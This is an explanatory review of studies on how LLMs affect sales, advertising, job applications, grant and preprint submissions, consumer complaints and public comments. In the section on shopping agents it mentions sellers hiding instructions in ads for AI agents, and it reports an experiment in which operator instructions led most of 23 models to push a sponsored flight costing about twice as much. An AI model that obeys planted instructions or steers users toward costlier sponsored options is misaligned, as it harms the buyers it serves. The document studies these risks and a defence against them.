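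Customers may react badly to learning that the salesperson is a machine. Tannenbaum cites an earlier field experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019) on loan renewals. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, but telling customers about the chatbot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant and still increased revenue. People may have become used to chatbots since 2019, or they may mind them less when they open a chat themselves than when a lender contacts them.

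### Advertisements written by AI

An advertisement has much less room than a conversation, so the number of facts matters less and the wording matters more. The retailer tried AI on two kinds of advertisement. In one trial, 13.7 million customers received phone notifications. Staff wrote about 2,000 different messages for the control group. In the other group, about 40% of customers received AI-written messages, in nearly 2.7 million versions.

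The share of customers who bought something that day rose by 3%, but from a base of only 0.16%. That is one extra buyer for every 21,000 people in the AI group or, if the 40% were chosen at random, one for every 8,300 who received an AI message. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, writing 8,300 messages would cost less than $2, even at 200 words each. The average buyer spent $15.52, so even this small effect could pay for the writing. But total sales did not rise significantly. The trial also changed both the writer and the amount of variety, so it can't show how much tailoring contributed.

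AI did no better than people in the other trial. The retailer used it to rewrite the titles of products advertised on Google, and sales of those products fell by 4.5%, though the drop could be due to chance. The advertisements also got fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model, which had no special training for advertising, dropped keywords that shoppers search for.

Training on results can fix that kind of mistake. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that Meta trained to write advertisements people would click on. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta could see which text got more clicks. The researchers used these pairs to train a second model that scores any text for its likely appeal. The writing model then produced many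 texts and learned to maximise

reward = predicted appeal − β × departure from the original model − α × length,

where α and β set how heavily the last two terms count. The reward has no term for accuracy, so a false promise that attracts clicks would score as well as a true one. The check on accuracy is the advertiser, who has to approve each text before Facebook shows it.

Meta compared this model with an earlier one that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. The trial covered 34,849 American advertisers over ten weeks in 2024. Advertisers with the new model got clicks on about 3.3% of views, compared with 3.1% for those with the earlier one, a relative gain of 6.7% (with a range from under 1% to about 13%). They also used more versions of each advertisement, 19.9 per advertiser compared with 16.8. Some of the gain may have come from Facebook having more texts from which to pick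 the most successful.

Both groups had AI help, so the trial measures what training on clicks adds, not how AI compares with human copywriters. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, measured clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear answer. But a higher click rate could come from text that describes a product more precisely and attracts people who want it, or from misleading text that attracts people who leave as soon as they see the product. Distinguishing the two would require data on purchases, returns and complaints.

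### Advertising inside chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, with US adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the advertisements are labelled, appear separately from the answer and do not influence it. The company matches them to the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats. It keeps them away from topics such as health and politics, and advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks.

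ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by 31 August, or about a dollar a year for each weekly user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October. It puts the number of countries with ChatGPT Ads at 89, although The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83. Growth in spending doesn't prove that the advertisements work, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies had complained about weak results just days before the revenue announcement.

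*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares other companies' official statements on advertising as of May 2026. Microsoft sold advertisements that it kept separate from its assistant's answers, and Google sold them in its AI search. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and of paid influence on its answers.

The same comparison describes how OpenAI sells ad space, through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a laptop that suits the user has a relevance of 0.9 and its maker bids $2 a click, while a less suitable laptop has a relevance of 0.4 and its maker bids $3. The first maker wins by 1.8 to 1.2 and pays 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or $1.33, a click.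 If the second maker raises its bid to $5, its score rises to 2.0 and it wins. Weighting by relevance therefore favours products that suit the user, but a high enough bid can still win for a less suitable one.

If OpenAI keeps advertisements out of its answers, ChatGPT is closer to the e-book study's placement conditions than to its persuasion conditions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a language model that reads the chat and proposes advertisements, separately from the system that writes the reply. A user who sees an advertisement for a laptop, for example, can then compare it with an answer that no one has paid to change.

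In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a newer format, Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots sponsored by a business that users can talk to after clicking its advertisement. A Korean news report, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), adds that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and separates them from both ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation. This gives customers some protection, because they know the whole conversation is a sales pitch and can go back to ChatGPT to ask about rival products. The labelled readers in the e-book study lacked this protection because a single chatbot both sold products and gave advice.

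AI also increasingly makes the advertisements. Businesses can create them in ChatGPT by writing a few prompts. They can supply a website address and get suggested text and pictures, according to 최, and OpenAI is introducing tools that adjust the wording to the conversation and translate it into the user's language. Translation would let a small shop advertise in languages none of its staff can read. Buying advertising space is also becoming more automatic. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can now use two outside companies' software to set budgets, place bids and upload advertisements.

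### When software does the shopping

A customer can also ask an AI agent to compare products or buy one, and sellers then have to persuade software. An agent running on GPT-6 Luna could read the 10,000 messages for about 27 cents, a task that would take a person 133 hours. Burying an awkward fact in a long document is therefore less likely to work. Leaving the fact out is also less likely to work, because the agent can ask every seller the same questions and treat a missing answer as a bad sign.

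Agents have weaknesses that a crowd of human shoppers does not. Shoppers differ, so a phrase that wins over one may annoy another. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, and a seller can privately and cheaply test descriptions on that model until one works, then use it on all of them. A seller can also hide instructions in an advertisement, hoping the agent will follow them. This isn't persuasion, because it gives no reason to buy. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of servers that deliver advertisements to AI agents, cites earlier research on such attacks.

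The company that operates the agent has the most direct influence, because it writes the standing instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 leading models acting as travel assistants. The operator's instructions gently steered the models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of them recommended it. The harm is easier to see here than in the e-book study, because the traveller pays about double and a more flattering description of the flight doesn't make up the difference. If the assistant can also make the booking, she may never see the cheaper flight.

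The experiment tested pressure from an operator, not from an airline writing its own listing, so it does not show how easily sellers can sway an agent that works only for the buyer. *Just Ask for a Table* also tested a defence. In twelve LLMs, a user request of about thirty tokens (some 22 words) was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations. Asking for a table probably helps because the model has to give the same details for every flight, including the price, and so can't praise one option at length and barely describe the others. A traveller can do this for free, but only if she thinks to ask before the agent buys the ticket.

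## Platform records: hiring after job applications became cheap to write

The job platform Freelancer.com has records of applications and hiring from before and after LLMs arrived. Employers post short jobs, such as building a web page, and workers around the world reply with a price and a written proposal that serves as a cover letter. The site ranks the replies mainly by each worker's reputation on the platform, and the employer hires one applicant or nobody.

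Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs that employers posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about halfway through this period. In April 2023, Freelancer.com added an AI tool that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile with one click. Only workers on certain paid plans can use the tool, and employers can't see who has used it.

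### How the researchers scored tailoring and effort

Galdin and Silbert had an LLM compare each proposal with its job post and answer nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. They scored all the proposals from before ChatGPT and a large sample of the later ones. Five questions are about tailoring: whether the worker has read the details, avoided stock phrases, understood the goal, understood how hard the job is, and shown initiative. The other four cover relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The total is

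score = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring points + general points).

Tailoring points count double, and the total is rescaled to run from 0 to 18. A proposal with 6 of the 10 tailoring points and 5 of the 8 general points scores 10.9. A proposal that differs by less than 4% from another by the same worker gets no tailoring points. On a small sample, the LLM's scores were as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

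Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the moment she sent her proposal. This is a rough measure because it includes interruptions, such as phone calls. They dropped times under 4 seconds or over 12 minutes, and had usable times for about 70% of applications. Before ChatGPT, the average time was about a minute and a half for an 89-word proposal.

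In that period, proposals that took longer to write scored higher, even among proposals by the same worker. Among hired workers, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Much of this association disappeared after the researchers controlled for time spent on the proposal, so tailoring seems to have been useful largely as a sign of effort. Employers favoured workers with more tailoring points, but general points made no measurable difference to their choices.

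### What tailoring was worth before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert estimated how price, reputation and the tailoring score affected employers' choices, then used the estimates to put a dollar value on tailoring. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $25.67 less.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
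| Average time per proposal | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Value of a score one SD higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one SD higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The later figures are for jobs posted after 26 March 2024, except for applications per job, which cover the whole period after ChatGPT's release.

The value of tailoring therefore fell by 42%. Scores had also become more spread out, so one SD covered more points. The value of a single point fell by almost two-thirds, from about $9.20 to $3.30. Galdin and Silbert write in their abstract that employers were willing to pay for tailoring before LLMs but not after. That claim is stronger than their own estimate, in which tailoring kept some of its value.

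The timing suggests that LLMs were the cause. Before ChatGPT, a score three points higher was associated with a 30–40% better chance of getting the job. This advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its own tool. But applications per job also doubled, and LLMs may have changed which coding jobs people wanted to outsource.

Employers had good reason to pay less attention to tailoring. Proposals written with the site's tool had an average tailoring score of 11.9, and those that took longer scored lower. Among workers hired after March 2024, the score no longer predicted a five-star rating. Time spent still did, but employers can't see it. Scores on Freelancer.com varied more than before, whereas ChatGPT made pitches more similar in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues. Perhaps the scores varied more because only some workers used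 AI, but employers could no longer learn much about workers from the differences.

### Simulating a market without informative letters

These records don't show how good the hired workers were. To estimate what would happen if letters lost all their value, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT:

1. Each worker has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest payment she would accept for the job. She chooses a price and an amount of effort to maximise: chance of getting the job × (price − cost) − effort² ÷ (2e^ability). Effort is therefore cheaper for abler workers.
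2. More effort raises the expected score of her proposal, but chance also affects it.
3. The employer sees the price, the score and facts such as the worker's country and reputation. He estimates her ability from the score and those facts, then hires whoever offers the best combination of ability and price, or nobody.

The researchers then used employers' choices to estimate how a worker's chance of being hired depended on her price and effort. Assuming she had chosen the best price for herself, they could calculate her cost from that price. For example, a worker might ask for $140 when each extra dollar would reduce her chance of getting the job by 1% of its current level. At the best price, the possible gain from asking for another dollar equals the expected loss from the lower chance, so 1% of (140 − cost) equals $1, and her cost is $40.

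Effort reveals ability in a similar way. If two workers would gain equally from another minute of effort, but one stops after one minute and the other after two, then in the model the second worker is abler, because she must find effort easier. Galdin and Silbert used these estimates to calculate the average ability of workers with each score, and found that employers would pay $52 for one standard deviation of ability.

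The score was a fairly good guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55. Reputation, country and how soon a worker found the job post together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able workers tended to have slightly higher costs, which made it harder for them to compete on price.

In the simulation, Galdin and Silbert removed the letters. Workers chose only a price, and employers assumed that each had the average ability of workers with the same visible characteristics. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The changes also depended on workers' costs:

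| | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able workers with high costs lost the most because they had needed good letters to justify their prices. Weak workers with high costs gained the most in percentage terms, but employers still seldom hired them.

The average winning price fell by 5%, from $108 to about $103. Workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%. Employers' gains rose by less than 1%, since lower prices made up for the weaker workers they hired. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by 1%.

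All these figures are simulated rather than observed, and the simulation assumes that letters lose all their value while nothing else changes. In the actual records, tailoring kept more than half its value per standard deviation, and employers gave more weight to reputation, a weight the simulation holds fixed. Winning prices did fall by 4.6% in the records, but this does little to confirm the model, because the number of applicants per job had doubled and that alone could have lowered prices.

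The result also depends on how Galdin and Silbert measured ability, because they did not test anyone's programming. A good programmer who hates writing letters would count as less able. If she got more work once letters stopped mattering, that would show up in the simulation as a loss of merit. The link between effort and five-star ratings suggests that the measure captures something employers want, but only workers who got the job were rated.

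### A one-click cover letter

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used the launch of Freelancer.com's tool to measure its effect on the workers who had it. They studied 5.5 million applications for about 107,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. Their simpler measure of tailoring counts the words a letter shares with the job post and gives more weight to unusual ones, so a shared "WordPress" counts for more than a shared "experience".

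The researchers compared workers whose plans included the tool with those whose plans did not, before and after the launch. If the two groups' results would otherwise have moved in parallel, any extra change among workers with access is the effect of the tool. Access raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 0.43 percentage points. Many workers with access didn't use the tool, so the estimated effect of using it is larger, at 3.56 points, or about half the original callback rate of 7%.

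This estimate is uncertain. Cui and colleagues describe it as significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and the advantage faded after two months. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, and the estimate would be about twice as large without an adjustment for that release. Workers also compete for callbacks, so part of the gap may reflect losses among those without the tool. The estimates for job offers were too imprecise to show whether the tool helped people get hired.

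Individual users may have gained, but letters became less informative for everyone. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the link with job offers fell by 79%. Only 17% of letters came from the tool, though workers may have written others with ChatGPT. An employer who can't tell which letters are AI-written has to discount all the well-tailored ones, including those that people wrote themselves.

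Review scores became 5% better at predicting whom employers messaged, but no better at predicting whom they hired. The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project did not change noticeably. The shift to reputation looks much larger in Galdin and Silbert's figures, where its dollar value rose by 65%. The two studies measure the shift differently, but timing may also matter, because Cui and colleagues cover only the first five months after the launch, while Galdin and Silbert's later estimates start almost a year after it. Both studies use the same site, so their agreement about tailoring is weak evidence about other labour markets.

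More than three-quarters of the tool's letters went out within a minute of the worker's click. An extra 3.5 minutes of editing was associated with a 0.31-percentage-point higher chance of an offer, a large difference when the average chance was 0.6%, but workers may edit more when a job suits them. If editing helps, it probably improves something that tailoring scores don't measure, since more time spent on AI-written proposals was associated with lower tailoring scores in Galdin and Silbert's data.

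### Letters for jobs at large companies

A cover letter for a permanent job is longer than a Freelancer.com proposal, and employers usually read it more carefully. *Labor market signals* reports an experiment from spring 2024 in which 137 Dutch university students applied for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Each student had an hour to write a letter. A randomly selected group could use ChatGPT 3.5 and got a ten-minute guide to prompting it. The others got a guide to LinkedIn and had no access to LLMs. Two recruiters from the chosen company, who didn't know about the comparison, graded each application and rated how likely they were to invite the applicant for an interview.

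Using ChatGPT raised the grades of students' cover letters by just over 0.2 standard deviations but did not lead to more interviews, because it did not improve the two things recruiters cared about most, the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT to help explain their motivation, without success. The letters had 39% fewer grammatical errors, but they also used longer words and were harder to read.

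With only 137 applicants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on interviews. The model was also weak by current standards, which is why the co-author Niccolò Zaccaria calls the results conservative in the SUFE university newsletter article *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*. A current model that asks the applicant why she wants the job might write a much better section on motivation. That could win her an interview, but it would also make motivation easier to fake.

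The lack of extra interviews contrasts with the callbacks on Freelancer.com. Professional recruiters graded every one of the students' letters, which averaged 430 words, nearly five times the length of a typical Freelancer.com proposal before ChatGPT. On a crowded site where many proposals are generic, showing that you have read the job post may be enough to get a message.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters evaluated some of the same letters. Some recruiters learned which letters had AI help, while others knew only that some did. This information made no difference on average, but recruiters who had it gave higher ratings to the best letters written without AI and were more likely to invite their writers. Recruiters who weren't told could identify the AI-assisted letters no better than by guessing. A strong writer would therefore benefit from proving that she wrote her letter without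 AI, but she would need evidence beyond the letter itself. Using a model based on both experiments, the researchers estimate that LLMs reduce the efficiency of matching by up to 0.8%.

Cowgill and colleagues' results for writers from countries where English is not a main language are hard to reconcile with what happened on Freelancer.com. By one of their measures, ChatGPT reduced evaluators' errors about these writers by about 16%, while increasing errors about writers from English-speaking countries by about 19%. Proposals across Freelancer.com became less informative, although about half of the site's workers before ChatGPT came from India or Pakistan and might have been expected to write more informative proposals with AI.

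Differences in how people used AI may explain this. In the experiment, people wrote a draft before using ChatGPT, whereas on Freelancer.com the tool writes the whole letter and most workers send it almost at once. Evaluators in the experiment also knew who had used ChatGPT. Many Indian and Pakistani freelancers write English well, so they may have little in common with the writers whom ChatGPT made easier to evaluate.

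### What newcomers face

AI improves cover letters most for workers who used to write generic ones. Cui and colleagues found that the best writers' letters improved 27% less than the worst writers'. This can help capable workers who struggled with letters, but it can also help weak workers look capable. Able workers with no track record have the most to lose, for the reasons Wojtowicz and DeDeo give.

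Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, a worker whose reputation was one standard deviation (SD) below a rival's could make up for it with a proposal score 1.1 SD higher. By 2024 she needed a score 3.1 SD higher. If her proposal was otherwise average, that would put her above the top of the 18-point scale. She would instead have to ask for about $46 less, roughly a third of the average price.

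Her proposal is also less likely to be read. Before ChatGPT, the proposals for an average job totalled about 2,600 words, which would take about ten minutes to read. Afterwards they totalled about 6,900 words, or 28 minutes. Employers responded by reading selectively. Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks and rankings that employers considered about 12 of 29 applications before ChatGPT and 17 of 63 afterwards. The site puts workers with good reputations near the top, so newcomers are the easiest to miss. Workers who had never had a job on the site also sent a larger share of applications, 20.7% compared with 12.5% before ChatGPT.

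In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, however, removing letters shifted much more work from able to weak workers within each reputation group than it did between groups. Able newcomers lost work mainly to weaker newcomers. If employers also come to rely more on reputation, as they seem to have done in practice, newcomers lose work to established workers as well.

Freelancers build up reviews quickly because their jobs are short. But Cui and colleagues point out that people applying for a first job or to college may have little other evidence of their ability when employers and colleges no longer give much weight to their writing.

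### What employers use instead

When Cowgill and colleagues asked people what they would rather use to judge job applicants, the most common answer was interviews, followed by information about applicants' backgrounds. Background can include things that have nothing to do with ability. Cowgill and colleagues say employers might fall back on demographic traits, as some did when US reforms removed criminal records from job applications. None of these hiring studies tests whether AI-written letters lead employers to do this.

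Employers relied on letters to draw up shortlists partly because interviews take up their time, but AI can now conduct interviews too. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which 70,000 applicants had an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still there after 30 days by 17%. The last two increases are almost equal, so the extra recruits must have been about as likely to stay for a month as the others. The AI also drew out more job-relevant information, and 78% of applicants preferred it to a human interviewer.

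The experiment compared two kinds of interview, so it doesn't show whether AI interviews can replace what employers used to learn from letters. But if AI interviews are cheap enough to offer to everyone, people without a track record can show what they know before an employer rejects them. Their answers will be good evidence only if applicants can't get them from an LLM during the call.

It is much less clear how far employers in general have changed their screening by late 2026. The Freelancer.com records end in July 2024. *Labor market signals* cites surveys from that year in which between 60% and 89% of recruiters in the US and the Netherlands still required a cover letter. An economist argues in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* that LLMs are making such letters obsolete as evidence of quality and interest, when a firm may have to sort through 250 or more candidates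 for one job. The Freelancer.com estimates support a weaker claim, since employers there still gave tailoring some weight more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could also hire more people for short trial periods and judge them by their work. This is easy enough on a site where most jobs take hours or days. For a permanent post, an applicant might have to leave a secure job to take the trial, and the strongest candidates may be the least willing to do so.

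## Institutional records: grants, papers, complaints and public comments

A research funder, a complaints office or a regulator usually has to deal with everything people send, whereas employers on Freelancer.com can ignore most of the applications they get. AI can affect these institutions in three ways: people may send more, they may write it better, and readers may learn less from how well it is written. Most institutions count what they receive, so an increase in volume is fairly easy to measure. Few keep the records that would show whether the quality of the writing has become less informative.

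### Scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before other experts have reviewed them. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To build a detector for LLM use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its wording with the originals'. They counted an author as an LLM user from the first paper whose abstract the detector flagged.

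Compared with similar authors who had no flagged papers, LLM users increased their output by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv. Authors with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries gained 24% to 46%. Names and institutions are a crude guide to first language, but this pattern is what one would expect if writing in English had been holding people back.

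The method probably exaggerates the gains. An author having a productive year posts more papers, which gives the detector more chances to flag one. The analysis may then attribute to the LLM an increase in output that had already begun. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. The detector also misses authors who heavily edit AI text, so they are counted in the comparison group.

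The researchers then asked whether good writing was still a sign of good research. They scored the complexity of each abstract from the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among flagged papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a big machine-learning conference.

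It isn't clear why the relationship reversed. Researchers with weak results may rely more on AI, which would make their prose more elaborate. Reviewers may also have come to dislike the style and marked down papers that were no worse than others. Either way, an editor who knew which papers had AI help could still learn something from the writing, because elaborate prose would be a good sign in papers without AI help and a bad sign in papers with it. Editors usually don't know, so the two relationships partly cancel out and editors can learn little from the writing.

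Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on an author's reputation and institution instead, as employers on Freelancer.com seem to have done. That would hurt many of the authors whose output grew most. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. They found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler, especially among authors working where English is not the native language. They suggest that LLMs help these authors get published but make science harder for the public to read.

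### Grant applications and preprint sites

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has accepted no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) since the deadline of 25 September 2025. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain its reviewers.

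The notice is good evidence that AI made it possible to submit applications in bulk, but it also states that relatively few investigators average more than six a year. It gives no figures for the total number of applications, and no evidence that they had become better written or harder to judge. A funder still has reason to act on a few extreme cases, because 40 applications from one investigator take as much of reviewers' time as one each from 40 investigators.

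arXiv's problem was broader. On 31 October 2025 its announcement *Attention Authors* (2025) set a new condition for two kinds of computer science paper: review articles, which survey other people's research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. A journal or conference must now accept them after peer review before arXiv will consider them. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that LLMs had made papers quick and easy to write, particularly those with no new research. According to 404 Media, arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules.

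Survey papers are especially vulnerable to being generated by AI because they contain little hard evidence. An experiment needs data that someone had to collect, but an LLM can write a plausible survey from existing papers. Part of a survey's value comes from its author reading and judging the work it covers, and readers can no longer assume that the author did this.

### Complaints about banks and credit reports

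The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards people's complaints about banks, lenders and credit reporting agencies to the companies concerned, and records how they respond. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | – |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
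| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

The rapid growth in complaints before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 must have had other causes. Credit reporting accounts for 88% of the 2025 complaints. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) mentions credit repair firms, advice on social media, and consumers who complain repeatedly, and lists LLMs and AI agents as a further complication. One visit to the website can also produce up to four complaints, one for each company named.

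In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate that LLMs had written or substantially changed 17.7% of complaint text by August 2024. If the same share of all complaints in 2024 had AI help, that would be about 560,000. Even if none of these would have been filed without AI, they would account for little more than a third of that year's increase of 1.5 million. The estimate may be too low, because newer models are harder to detect, and it doesn't cover 2025, when complaints doubled again.

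The evidence is better on whether AI helps the people who complain. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran an AI-text detector on 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They counted complaints as AI-written only if the detector rated them at least 99% likely to be so, and the share that met this threshold had reached 9.8% by the end of that period. After ChatGPT's release, companies gave some relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3% of these cases, compared with 39.9% for complaints that looked human-written.

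People who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so this gap may not measure the effect of AI use. Shin and colleagues therefore used two facts about each complainant's neighbourhood from before ChatGPT's release: how many homes had internet access, and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. If neither affects relief in any other way, the differences in AI use that they predict can be treated as if they were randomly assigned. On that assumption, using an LLM raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

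The researchers found no sign that either neighbourhood measure predicted relief in 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT. That supports the method, but it can't rule out later changes. For instance, if credit repair firms moved into the same neighbourhoods after 2022, their work could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Three experiments avoid this problem. ChatGPT edited real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts, and participants rated how likely they would be to offer compensation on a scale from 1 to 7. Editing raised the rating by 0.31 points among 301 online participants and by 0.32 among 303 people who had worked in finance. In the third experiment, where the edited complaints were no longer than the originals, it raised the rating by 0.17 points.

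In a pilot study, complaints that had actually won money scored 0.53 points higher than those that had not. Better presentation raised scores by between a third and three-fifths of that difference, although the participants were not spending their own or an employer's money.

Shin and colleagues describe LLMs as an equaliser. Their analysis suggests that people with a weaker chance of relief were more likely to use AI, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show that those people gained more from it than others would have. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern of use. By late 2024, LLMs accounted for 19.9% of complaint text from areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% from areas with more. But the share was much higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%).

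Whether the extra relief is good depends on which complaints received it. Someone with a real error on her credit report may previously have been denied relief because she explained it badly, and AI lets her explain it clearly. But more polished writing could also win relief for a complaint about an accurate record. The data include companies' decisions but don't indicate whether each complaint was justified.

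The complaints have also become less useful to regulators as evidence of which companies treat customers badly. The CFPB now considers the data too unreliable to reflect real market conditions. It blames misuse of its complaint system and inconsistent reporting by the credit agencies, so AI is at most part of the cause. The fraud figures also need to be read with caution, because a single credit agency accounted for over 90% of the roughly 469,800 complaints that companies returned in 2025 on suspicion of fraud.

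### Comments on southern California's gas appliance rules

Public comments are meant to tell officials what people think, so who sent them and how many people agree matter more than how well they are written. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would have set fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. It received more than 20,000 comments against them, compared with the usual handful for an agenda item, and its board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

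A *Los Angeles Times* investigation traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. CiviClick's website offers AI help in writing individual letters, but the reporters could not establish how the campaign used AI. The headline of Government Technology's reprint, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, therefore goes further than the evidence. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said the campaign had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns.

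The district's cybersecurity team asked a small number of the named senders whether they had sent or authorised the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the comments being unauthorised. The district said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion. Replies from 100 randomly chosen senders would have narrowed the range to about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate, if those who replied were typical.

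South Coast AQMD (2025) published a file of opposing comments from the month before the vote. One is a two-sentence note with a typing error, while another is a formal letter that cites both rules by number and the date of the public notice. Neither style shows whether a comment is genuine, since a resident may write formally or approve a letter that software drafted for her. Officials could once recognise an organised campaign by its identical letters, but they lose that clue if AI words each letter differently.

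Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so even a small influence could have mattered. But the board was also under other pressure. A US attorney had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, Klink said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about costs. No one can tell from this record how the board would have voted without the campaign.

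Even if all 20,000 comments were genuine, their number would have been weak evidence of public opinion. The district has more than 17 million residents, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, so there was about one comment for every 850 residents. If each message came from a different person on CiviClick's list, about 96% of those contacted sent nothing.

There is less doubt that unauthorised messages were sent in a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites reporting by the *San Francisco Chronicle*, which confirmed that at least 10 emails to the local air district were sent in the names of people who had not consented. The emails were sent through Speak4, another platform that uses AI. The Sierra Club supported the clean air rules, but the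 finding comes from the newspaper.

Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, counts at least 85 letters from the software company, which was paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group. The district's staff recommended delaying its water heater rule by a year. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council campaigned, though the council did not say what the money was for. Putting someone's name to a letter without permission doesn't require AI, and fake grassroots campaigns are much older than LLMs.

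### Who pays for the new rules

A cap like NIH's costs little to run and affects few people. An investigator can still use AI to write two good applications, but one who writes 40 has to choose which to submit. The cap doesn't make the remaining applications easier to judge. A regulator that accepts emails from anyone could not enforce a cap without checking identities, because it could not reliably count how many comments each person had sent.

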